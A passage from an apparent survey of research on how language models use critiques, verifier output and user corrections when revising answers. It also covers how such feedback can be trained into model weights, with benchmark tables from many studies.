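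The critiques by GPT-4.1 mini helped considerably compared with the binary message. The table shows how many percentage points they added after ten rounds on AIME 2024 (a maths competition) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 | +13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 | +10.6 |

Maverick reached 73.3 percent on AIME, 26.7 points above the binary condition. Both conditions have the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule, so the difference comes from the content of the feedback, not from retrying or selection. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is eight problems. Much of the feedback may also have been a worked solution with only its last line missing.

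Still, all the models stopped improving below the level they could have reached by acting on all the sound feedback they received. Most of the progress came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, ended 15 to 25 percent short of that level on AIME and 3 to 8 percent short on GPQA.

The GPQA results also show that models can fail to use even binary feedback. Each question has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt. Maverick had ten attempts with binary feedback and still got about 14 percent of the questions wrong. In the logs, models return to one or two favorite options after being told repeatedly that these were incorrect.

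OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the two Claude models' remaining failures by cause and attributed between 63 and 100 percent of them to resistance, meaning the feedback was sound but the model didn't follow it. Two human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96 percent of a sample.

"Resistance" includes ignoring advice, but also cases where a model may try to follow a correction and make a new mistake, or may be unable to do what the correction requires. In one test, models multiplied five-digit numbers in base 16. The filter hid only the final sum and left the partial products visible, yet no model exceeded 20 percent accuracy after ten rounds. The arithmetic was probably as much of an obstacle as any failure to take advice.

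### Hiding the answer to a factual question

The filter removes much more from some questions than from others. AIME and GPQA come with full worked solutions, so a critic can explain every step and withhold only the result. TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, supply only the answer, so the critic can give nothing but hints once the filter hides it.

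The causes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures fit this difference. O4-mini classified 25 percent of the failures on TriviaQA as due to poor feedback, and none of those on AIME or GPQA. With extended thinking, the figures were 28 percent on TriviaQA, 0 percent on AIME and 14 percent on GPQA.

One of the paper's examples of resistance comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat. GPT-4.1 mini replied that the mistake was to associate the revolution with that crop, and advised reviewing the historical timeline to find the cereal that came first. Scout chose wheat again. It ignored a clear sign that wheat was wrong, but the feedback contained no facts about any other crop, and the advice to review the timeline couldn't help if Scout hadn't learned it.

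*Feedback Friction* therefore measures how well models use hints on factual questions. It doesn't show whether a model would accept the fact itself, as a loop with a search engine would require. Verify-and-Edit is better evidence of that, because its generator corrected a large share of the answers sent for editing when it had the right paragraphs. An experimenter could settle the question by rerunning the TriviaQA and PopQA loops with the filter switched off. Any remaining failures would be failures to use a stated fact.

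### Possible causes and remedies

*Feedback Friction* tests several explanations for the plateau. Improvement on PopQA doesn't vary consistently with how often people view the relevant Wikipedia pages, as it should if models resisted correction mainly on familiar subjects. Longer chains of reasoning don't explain the plateau either, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. There is also no common core of impossible questions. Of the questions that at least one of the three Llama models never solved, the share that none of them solved was 36 percent on AIME, 20 percent or less on the other tests and under 1 percent on five-digit multiplication.

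*Feedback Friction* reports that a model's confidence in its answer predicts its resistance to feedback. The study measures confidence with *semantic entropy*, which is computed by having the model answer a question 50 times, grouping the responses by final answer, and taking the entropy across the groups. Low entropy means that the model nearly always gives the same answer. Feedback corrected almost none of the errors on questions with the lowest entropy, but 40 to 80 percent of those on questions with high entropy.

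This is an association, and the study's measure of confidence makes it hard to interpret as causal. The model gives its 50 answers with the feedback already in the prompt, so a model that keeps repeating a rejected answer will have low entropy because it is resisting. Models' own reports don't help explain the behavior either. When asked, they said more than 95 percent of the time that they understood the feedback, including when they went on to ignore it.

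The first attempted remedy made the sampling more random in each round. The answers became more varied but hardly more accurate. The second added a filter. In each round, the program drew 25 answers, discarded any that repeated an earlier wrong answer, and picked one of the rest at random. This improved accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, though it stayed below the ceiling. But the program eliminates the rejected answers for the model, so the filter doesn't really remedy the model's poor use of feedback.

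### Complete reports on simple requirements

A critic in *Feedback Friction* might still write something unclear or mistaken. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this possibility by using requirements that a program can check completely. A text might need an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases, or certain words in certain positions, or a set number of sentences without forbidden words. After each draft, the program lists every requirement the text still violates. For length, it gives the current count, the target and the number of words to add or remove. Each of 19 models could revise up to eight times.

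| Model | Success after eight revisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.4% |

These scores average over the three kinds of requirement. Two of the strongest models almost always succeeded, so not all language models are poor at applying explicit, mechanical corrections. *Feedback Friction* tested models from early 2025, and newer ones might have a smaller gap on its tests too. But removing six words is far easier than repairing an olympiad proof, and the instruction doesn't contradict the model's reasoning or knowledge. Success on these tasks can't show that newer models also act on corrections that do contradict them.

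Among the smaller models, size did not reliably predict success. On exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 79.4 percent of the time and Qwen3 32B only 30.0 percent. Jiang and colleagues also had pairs of models start from identical drafts. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 84.6 percent of the drafts written by Qwen3 14B, and Qwen3 14B succeeded on 15.8 percent of them, so better first drafts can't explain Llama's advantage.

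They then varied only the size of the requested change. When asked for changes ranging from removing 10 words to adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B changed the text's length by a median of zero words. This measures uptake directly, and it shows that the model often rewrites the text without making the requested change.

Failing models also repeated earlier drafts exactly, in 79 to 90 percent of failed runs depending on the type of requirement. To test whether the conversation history kept the models stuck, Jiang and colleagues took runs that had begun to repeat and deleted everything except the task, the current draft and its report. On the exact-length requirement, this raised the chance of a new draft on the next attempt by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points, and most of the runs still failed, since a model that abandons an old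 draft still has to make the right edit. With other models and requirements, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more likely.

### Editing the draft instead of sending a message

In *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the user corrects the faulty passage directly in the generator's response and deletes the later text that depends on it. The generator then continues from the corrected passage, so the error is no longer in its context.

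In the automated experiments, GPT-5-mini simulates the user. It has the correct answer but is not allowed to reveal it. It writes a critique, then uses it to rewrite the faulty sentence. Choi and colleagues compared three ways of delivering the correction: the critique as an ordinary message, the edited draft as a message at the end of the full conversation, and the edited draft as text for the generator to continue. The table shows the percentage solved by the last turn.

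| Test and generator | Critique as a message | Edited draft as a message | Editing in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| MATH-hard, Gemma 3 4B | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

On GPQA, most of the improvement came from replacing the critique with an edited draft. Choi and colleagues attribute this to *localisation*: the generator no longer has to find where the correction belongs. But the edit also adds content, because GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model than either generator, does some of the revision that the critique left to the generator. A fairer test would have GPT-5-mini include the corrected sentence in the critique too.

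The comparison between the last two columns is cleaner because both use an edited draft from the same editor. Continuing from the edited draft with the old conversation removed added 1.6 to 8.0 points. A careful human editor might achieve larger gains, since only 40.6 percent of GPT-5-mini's edits for Gemma on MATH-hard were appropriate.

Choi and colleagues also measured how much models use feedback that gives part of the answer. They used ZebraLogic puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. Each turn, a logic program identifies up to four wrong entries and gives their correct values, as in "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". The models adopted a smaller share of these corrections as the conversation grew longer, even though copying them should be easy. The sharpest fall came between the fifth and ninth turns. Eventually,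 the models were also fixing fewer than a tenth of the wrong entries that the feedback hadn't mentioned.

Some of the decline may occur because the puzzles still unsolved in later turns are the hard ones. Choi and colleagues therefore regenerated each response with only the latest draft and message in the prompt. This had no consistent effect on the uptake of stated values across the three models, so a long history isn't the whole explanation. Editing in place gave higher but still incomplete uptake in the later turns. The models reason through the puzzle again as they continue and sometimes overwrite an entry the editor has just corrected.

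Fifteen researchers also tried the method by refining summaries of papers they knew. They rated editing above sending messages on all five scales, with the largest difference in fatigue, and gave the highest ratings to a mode that allowed both. Several said editing is little help to someone who can see a passage is wrong but doesn't know how to fix it. The method also requires a model that can continue a partly written response, which most commercial providers don't offer.

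### Corrections from users

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared revisions with and without a user's message. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests and had another model insert a single error into each, such as swapping cause and effect. They did this for four types of error. The model that inserted the error knew exactly what was wrong, and it also wrote the messages in the style of a user. With a message that explained the fix, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6 percent of the errors, compared with 86.3 percent when it was only asked to improve the answer. Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9 percent with the message and 42.7 percent without it.

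On a smaller sample, they also tried less informative messages.

| Message | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, being told that there was an error accounted for about a third of the full benefit. The rest depended on the message's content.

When the messages came from real conversations, Gemini's rate was 89 percent with the message and 70 percent without it, and Qwen's was 53 percent with it and 26 percent without. These figures are weaker evidence because a language model judged whether each revision addressed the user's complaint, and its agreement with human annotators was low.

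Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that an automatic judge can miss such improvements. They took the inserted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when given the message, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not see the message, to pick the better revision. It chose the corrected one in only 54.6 percent of cases, and otherwise chose the faulty one or declared a tie. For revisions by the weaker Qwen3-8B, the same judge chose the corrected one 80.9 percent of the time. The researchers infer that a judge tends to overlook the errors that a model of similar ability can't fix unaided.

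## Feedback that makes the revision worse

In most of the last section's experiments, the feedback was sound, but it was hard to get the generator to act on it. But a generator that readily acts on feedback will also act on feedback that is false, incomplete or irrelevant to the task.

### True messages about the wrong goal

A program verifier checks a program against a *contract*, a formal statement of what the program must do. If the contract leaves out a requirement, the verifier will accept some wrong programs. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (Agrawal, 2026) uses language models to search for such programs, because they show what the contract is missing.

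In one task, a program is given a year and must return the next year whose digits are all different. Agrawal removed the contract's requirement that this be the earliest such year, so a program that always returns 9876 passes the weakened contract, even though the correct answer for 1987 is 2013. A program counts as a find if it passes the weakened contract, fails the full one, compiles and runs, and gives a wrong answer on at least one official test.

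The 12 tasks use Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Four models made three runs at each task, with three attempts per run, and the system kept the most promising attempt.

| What the second and third attempts received | Successful runs, of 144 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (each attempt started afresh) | 85 (59.0%) |
| The previous program, with every check marked "not evaluated" | 71 (49.3%) |
| The previous program and its compiler, verifier and test results | 39 (27.1%) |
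| The previous program and a request to assess it | 34 (23.6%) |

The success rate was 31.9 points lower with real feedback than with fresh attempts. The "not evaluated" condition is a placebo with the same format as the real feedback and nearly the same length. Based on this comparison, 9.7 points of the loss come from revising an earlier program instead of starting afresh, and the other 22.2 come from the content of the results.

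Those results were true, and every prompt still asked for a wrong program that the contract would accept. Agrawal attributes the gap to feedback about correctness steering the model towards a correct program, which is useless here. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the compiler, verifier and test messages. Syntax errors explain only a little of the gap, which was still 27.1 points after automatic syntax repair.

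Feedback made the later attempts nearly useless. Three attempts with feedback succeeded about as often as a single fresh attempt, which had a success rate of 26.4 percent. The paper's title slightly misdescribes this damage. Feedback couldn't erase a good program the model had already found, because the system could always return the first attempt.

All four models showed a gap of at least 30 points. But in smaller tests with two other verification languages, Dafny and Lean, the feedback loop did slightly better than fresh attempts, so the effect may be specific to Verus or to these tasks.

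A critic can also miss the goal because it doesn't know it. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with hidden grading criteria, some of them hard to guess. In one, the model plays a strength coach for women and has to turn down a man's request for a training plan and explicitly say that his gender is the reason. Of the criteria that the first attempt failed, the best later attempt met 36.5 percent with independent retries, 36.8 percent with critiques from a model that lacked the criteria, and 73.8 percent with critiques from a model that had them. The uninformed critiques may have been sensible, but they helped no more than another try. Part of the informed critic's advantage is probably answer leakage, since its critique can state the hidden requirement.

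### Checker output that is incomplete or misread

In *Beyond QASecClaw*, Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whether an assertion in a Java program could fail. They compared its verdicts with and without the output of JBMC, a tool that searches a program's possible runs for a violation. The table shows average results on 32 programs. The last row gives the results of a method that uses no language model and accepts a failure reported by JBMC only if the failure also occurs when the program runs in Java.

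| Source of the verdict | Correct | Wrong | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12.7 | 1 | 18.3 |
| Model with JBMC's raw output | 22.0 | 7 | 3 |
| JBMC with failures re-run in Java | 26 | 0 | 6 |

The raw output helped the model settle many more cases, but it also led to six more wrong verdicts. One reason is that JBMC simplifies strings and library functions, which can produce failures that don't occur in real Java. In a larger set of 111 programs, 12 of the 37 failures JBMC reported for the assertion in question did not recur in Java. Another eight reports concerned a different property. The model's prompt included JBMC's record of which properties had failed, but not the results of re-running the failures.

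Unreliable reports can't explain every error, though. Re-running the failures gave the correct verdict for 26 of the 32 programs and left six undecided, but the model was wrong about seven in each run. So in every run, the model must have misjudged at least one program for which JBMC's report indicated the right verdict.

Another experiment by Al Mamun and colleagues shows that the model could badly misread evidence. The model had to accept evidence that applied to a program and reject the rest. In one program, a function returns nothing when its input is 0, which crashes the code that calls it. A valid evidence package covers every input from 0 to 15 and reports the crash, while a misleading one leaves out 0 and reports no fault.

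The model accepted at most 3 percent of the misleading packages, but it also rejected 70 to 100 percent of the valid ones. In the responses the researchers inspected, the model rejected accurate evidence of a defect on the grounds that the program was defective. JBMC's output made this worse, and on a second set of 20 programs the model rejected every valid package. However, all the valid packages reported a failure and all the misleading ones reported success, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would accept a valid proof that a program is safe.

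Accurate verifier output can also mislead if it can support only one of the possible answers. In *CLAIMSCOPE*, Akhtar (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for a verdict on each of 72 mathematical claims, 33 of them true, and for a counterexample to any claim it judged false. A program then checked the counterexample. The program could confirm that a claim was false but never that it was true, because a counterexample can fail just because the model chose badly.

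In its first drafts, the model called all 39 false claims false, along with 26 of the 33 true ones. With the checker's feedback, the number of working counterexamples to the false claims rose from 15 to 23, but the model corrected none of its 26 mistaken verdicts. With only a generic warning that the counterexample might be wrong, the number of true claims it judged correctly rose from seven to nine.

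For 12 of the 26 wrongly rejected claims, the checker's message was that the counterexample's number of steps didn't match its number of inputs. This was accurate, but it directed the model to fix the counterexample when no valid one exists. Of the 27 audits that changed after feedback, 26 changed only the counterexample. For the other 14 wrongly rejected claims, the message was that the counterexample didn't refute the claim. Since 15 false claims got the same message, it contained almost no information about the verdict.

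The improvement on false claims was also less impressive than it looked. Akhtar took the first drafts and applied a simple rule that made the number of steps match the number of inputs. This alone produced 23 working counterexamples.

### Revisions that break what was right

Even when a critique is correct and the generator follows it, the revision may damage something else. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each question came with a list of points that a good report should cover. A simulated user asked for one missing point, and the agent revised its report.

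The agents added the requested point more than 90 percent of the time. But on average, their revisions weakened or dropped 31 percent of the points that the first report had fully or partly covered. At that rate, revising a report that covered eight points would add one point and weaken or drop about two and a half. Overall coverage fell for four of the five agents.

Some of this damage comes from rewriting itself. When the user only asked the agent to reflect on its report and revise it, the figure averaged 13 percent. It was 21 percent for formatting requests, which should have left the content alone. An automatic judge scored the coverage, so random scoring errors may account for part of these figures, although two of the researchers agreed with about 96 percent of a sample of its judgments.

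Later revisions also undid some earlier corrections. Perplexity's agent, Sonar Deep Research, satisfied 90 percent of the user's requests after its first revision, but after its third, it satisfied only 66 percent of all requests made up to that point. When asked to reflect, the same agent returned a report with no citations 68 percent of the time.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage without any critique. They had 19 models edit documents and then undo each edit, so that perfect editing would restore the original. The three best models preserved about 94 to 97 percent of the content after two steps, but lost a quarter of it on average after 20. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

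Whether revision is worthwhile depends on how many drafts are right to begin with. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* expresses the change in accuracy as

(1 − A) × R − A × H,

where A is the accuracy of the first drafts, R the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.1 70B revised its answers without outside feedback. It corrected 35 percent of the wrong ones and spoiled only 5.4 percent of the right ones, yet accuracy fell by 1.1 points because 89 percent had been right at the start. With first drafts that are 95 percent accurate, a reviser that fixes half of the errors has to spoil fewer than 2.6 percent of the right answers to come out ahead.

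Models differ greatly in how well they meet this condition. In *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026), models could request extra footage before answering questions about a video. Gemini 3.8 Flash corrected 61.0 percent of the errors it made when answering directly, and got 5.2 percent of its previously right answers wrong. Qwen 3.7 Flash corrected 33.4 percent and got 20.6 percent wrong. The extra footage caused few, if any, of Qwen's losses, since 112 of those 116 answers were already wrong after the first round, before any footage came back.

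### A wrong score and a wrong sentence

A wrong critique can introduce an error that no earlier draft contained, whereas a wrong score can only promote a draft that already exists. Suppose all eight drafts about Nyskohus correctly name Adelaide City as the club. If a scorer mistakenly gives each draft 0.1, reranking still returns one of them, so the mistake does no harm. If a critique names the wrong club, the generator may copy that name into the next draft.

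A wrong score can do serious damage when the drafts differ. *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a case in which a model wrote 16 versions of a code edit, seven of them correct. A faulty score gave a single incorrect version 61.8 percent of the weight in the final choice. This lowered the expected success rate to 15.7 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for a random choice. The correct versions were still available, so a better scorer could have chosen one.

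Choosing among 16 fixed drafts conveys at most four bits, whether the choice is good or bad. A sentence of feedback has no such limit, so it can convey more misinformation too. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in critiques of video captions. An *insertion error* adds a false point, possibly to a critique of a caption that was already right. A *replacement error* swaps a true correction for a false one, for example by changing "black, not white" to "blue, not white" in a comment about a man's clothes. If the generator follows the critique, an insertion error can make a correct caption wrong, and the replacement error in this example leads it to replace one wrong colour with another.

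Feedback can make a revision worse without asserting anything. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", although some other models abandoned none.

Scores lose much of their safety advantage over textual feedback when they decide whether a draft gets revised. If a verifier wrongly rejects a good draft, the generator has to rewrite it and may introduce a new error, as Gemini did when the same message, sent regardless of the drawing, made it revise correct ones. A fair comparison would corrupt the same share of verdicts in both channels, sending them as scores to a reranker in one condition and as sentences to a reviser in the other.

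### Filtering, rewording and withholding feedback

Checking a tool's output before the generator receives it is an obvious precaution. In the Java experiment, re-running the reported failures eliminated the wrong verdicts and left six programs unresolved. But Al Mamun and colleagues never gave the model the checked output, so they didn't measure how much it would improve the model's verdicts.

They did test a filter that compared the model's verdicts with the verifier's evidence. In three runs on a set with four real defects, the model dismissed the defect in 11 of 12 cases, even though its prompt contained a counterexample. The filter blocked all 11 dismissals. This is a weak argument for combining the model with the verifier, since the verifier alone had already classified every case correctly.

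For the contract task, Agrawal recommends saving and certifying the wrong program before attempting any correction. A model then uses that program to repair the contract, and new attempts implement the repaired version. These implementations met the full requirements 81.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent when the wrong programs came from the feedback loop and 29.2 percent without contract repair. When the wrong programs came from an earlier search without feedback, the rate was 77.1 percent, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping feedback out of the search. For three tasks, the feedback loop had found so few valid programs that the repair sometimes had to start from an uncertified one, which also lowered the feedback loop's score.

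Chen and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the damage to reports. One turned the user's request into a step-by-step edit plan, and the other passed the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions. The table gives the results on 75 questions. The last column shows the change in the share of cited claims that their sources support.

| Agent and method | Covered points damaged | Change in coverage | Change in citation support |
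|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| … with an edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| … with a separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| … with an edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| … with a separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

Both methods were much better at preserving what the reports covered, but the separate reviser made the loss of citation support worse.

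Rewording the record of a failure can reduce the copying seen in the Lean experiments. *Feedback That Backfires* tested six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the context included a failed tool call and its error message, the probability of choosing the same call from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76 percent of the underlying effect, while telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the whole record led to even more repetition because, without random sampling, the model produced the same call again from the original prompt.

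When sampling is random, writing a new answer looks safer than revising the old one. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) has the model start afresh whenever a verifier judges its answer wrong. This made 4.5 percent of the right answers wrong, compared with 14.0 percent for a method that revised repeatedly. The model also drew on stored examples of earlier mistakes when it wrote the new answers, so starting afresh may not explain the whole difference.

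A system can also leave good drafts alone, as Verify-and-Edit does when most of its chains agree. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) retried only solutions in which it detected a defect. These were 877 of 1,920 solutions, including 372 of the 384 wrong ones. Retrying them with detailed feedback raised accuracy by 8.5 points to 88.5 percent.

Predicting which drafts to revise is harder without a good defect detector. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* trained filters to make this prediction from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while using the filter raised it to 86.0. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, and using the filter prevented the entire gain.

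A model's initial confidence alone is a poor predictor of whether revision will spoil its answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that, given one answer that revision would spoil and one that it wouldn't, confidence typically identified the one that would be spoiled about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An uncertain answer may be wrong in a way that revision can't fix, so a useful filter has to predict the effect of the revision as well as the quality of the draft.

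## Whether the correction lasts once it leaves the context

A revise loop doesn't change the generator's weights, so the critique is lost when the system clears the context, and the next user to ask about John Nyskohus may again get the answer Odd Grenland. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) lists three uses of feedback. Two change the weights: supervising the model's behavior on the task and training the model on the feedback text itself. The third is keeping that text as context for later attempts.

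A test score can rise because the weights have retained a fact (such as Nyskohus's club), a skill (such as finding a route through a maze), or a habit (such as rereading an answer before giving it).

### Training the first draft on the revision

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive critiques during training but not when they are used. Each training example is one round of a revise loop. The model answers a problem x₀ with y₀, a judge writes a critique c₀, and the model writes a revision y₁ from a prompt x₁ that contains the problem, answer and critique. A reward R scores each answer, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

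Rewarding a model for both its first and revised answers teaches it to revise, but often does little to improve its first answers. On shortest-path puzzles, a model trained this way solved 38 percent on the first attempt and 84 percent after a critique.

Song and colleagues therefore train the model to give the revised answer straight away, which they call *self-distillation*. The weights move in the direction

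E[ (R(x₀, y₁) − b) × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) ],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y in response to x, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and b is the average reward of the first answers to the same problem. The model wrote y₁ with the critique in its prompt, but the update makes y₁ more likely in response to x₀ alone. If b were the average reward of the revisions instead, the update would vanish whenever they were all right. With eight revisions that are each right 95 percent of the time, that would happen in about two-thirds of cases.

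An exact update would also multiply each term by π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁), because the model sampled y₁ from prompt x₁ rather than x₀. This ratio varies widely for long answers, which made training unstable, so Song and colleagues leave it out and accept some bias.

Their second method, *feedback modelling*, trains the model to predict the critique. It maximises

J − λ × E[ −log π(c | x, y) ],

where J is the expected reward over both answers, λ is a weight, and the prompt in the second term asks the model to criticise answer y to problem x. In the Nyskohus case, either method could put the words "Adelaide City" into the text the model learns to produce. A scalar reward can only reinforce answers that the model already gives.

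The learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and the judge was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The scalar baseline was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those with above-average reward. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, without a critique.

| Test | Before training | Scalar reward | Both answers rewarded | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
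|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (distances in a grid) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The test puzzles were new ones of the same kinds, so the model must have learned something more general than the answers to its training problems. On Shortest Path, part of the gain came from no longer answering "infeasible" to every grid. Song and colleagues report that training on scalar reward alone got stuck on that answer, while the critiques pointed out possible moves. On Binary Matrix, rewarding both answers was enough to produce nearly the whole gain. In maths, the improvements over scalar reward are much smaller, at two to four points.

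When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the judge was about 30 times the size of the learner and had no reference answers, so its critiques relied on its own ability to solve the problems. Some of the gain may be ordinary transfer from a large model to a small one. Training the learner directly on the judge's solutions would show whether critiques transfer that ability better.

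Feedback modelling also lets the model criticise its own answers at inference time. Its accuracy on Knights and Knaves and MATH500 rose further over up to five rounds of self-criticism, with most of the gain in the first few. This is more direct evidence that the model learned to check its work than a higher first-attempt score would be.

### Attaching a critique to parts of the draft

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, convert a critique into a reward for each token. GPT-4o first reasons about a draft, then writes a critique and lists the spans of the draft that the critique praises or faults. A smaller model learns to produce both the critique and the list. During training, each token yₜ gets a reward δₜ of +1 in a good span, −1 in a poor one and 0 elsewhere, and the basic update is

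Σₜ δₜ × ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The full method feeds these rewards into PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so that each token also gets credit for what follows it.

Text2Grad uses a critique to decide where to apply a reward, and discards the rest of the critique's content. In one example, a program has to decide whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order. The critique explains that the program never checks the joined strings, and the faulty loop gets a negative reward. This makes the loop less likely but doesn't supply the missing check, which has to come from the model's own samples. Similarly, a critique naming Adelaide City as the right club would make "Odd Grenland" less likely, but wouldn't make "Adelaide City" more likely unless the model happened to write it.

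Knowing where to apply the reward still helps. Training with targeted rewards raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on four sets of programming problems from 61.1 to 66.1 percent, while PPO with one reward per program raised it to 62.5. On summaries, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written ones, was 29.1 with targeted rewards and 26.2 with PPO.

Programming accuracy fell to 59.2 percent when GPT-4o marked spans without first explaining its judgment. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the language feedback is essential. However, the model being trained never receives the explanation as text. The result shows that explaining first helps the critic choose better spans.

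### Compiler messages in the weights

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the model as its own teacher. After a failed attempt y, they put the feedback f into the prompt and have the same model recompute the probability of each possible token v at each position of the old attempt. The training signal is

log [ π(v | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ],

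which is positive for tokens that the feedback makes more likely. In their example, a function returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the part of the old code that includes n.

On 131 recent programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 percent this way, compared with 41.2 percent using GRPO and 27.9 percent before training. An ablation varied the contents of the teacher's prompt, and this table shows the trained model's accuracy for each version, measured earlier in training.

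| Added to the teacher's prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9 |
| A correct solution by the same model, if it had found one | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 44.5 |

Adding the failed attempt did harm here too. The share of the teacher's new programs that produced exactly the same error or output as the failed one rose from 10 to 30 percent, much like the copying in the Lean experiments.

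The model apparently trained on the same 131 problems used to measure its progress, with some of the unit tests held back. The score therefore shows that corrections to particular programs lasted, but not that the model improved at programming in general. Hübotter and colleagues trained on just one hard problem, updating the weights after each failure instead of adding the failure to the prompt. Their method found solutions as often as resampling or a long conversation did, in a third as many attempts, but each attempt also required a training step.

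### Which part of the message training uses

In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes solutions and a stronger teacher supplies a probability for every token as a training target. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies a weakness in this method. The teacher's accuracy fell from 82 to 29 percent as it continued from longer portions of a student's wrong solution, even though it could usually solve the same problems from scratch. It often ended with the student's wrong answer. But when the teacher was asked to list the student's errors, 73 to 81 percent of those it listed were real, no matter how badly it did at continuing the solution.

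The paper's method, CriticOPD, therefore has the teacher criticise each wrong solution. The student keeps its text up to the last error, reads the critique and writes a new ending. The teacher scores this ending with the critique in its prompt, and the student trains on it without the critique. Each token ỹₜ of the new ending has the training signal

log π_T(ỹₜ | h, c) − log π_S(ỹₜ | h),

where π_T is the teacher, π_S the student, c the critique and h the problem and the solution so far.

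An ablation changed the message. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the scores average six maths tests.

| Message before the new ending | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message or rewriting (ordinary distillation) | 50.2 |
| The reference answer alone | 48.7 |
| "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." | 53.1 |
| The critique without the answer | 53.7 |
| The critique and the answer | 54.6 |

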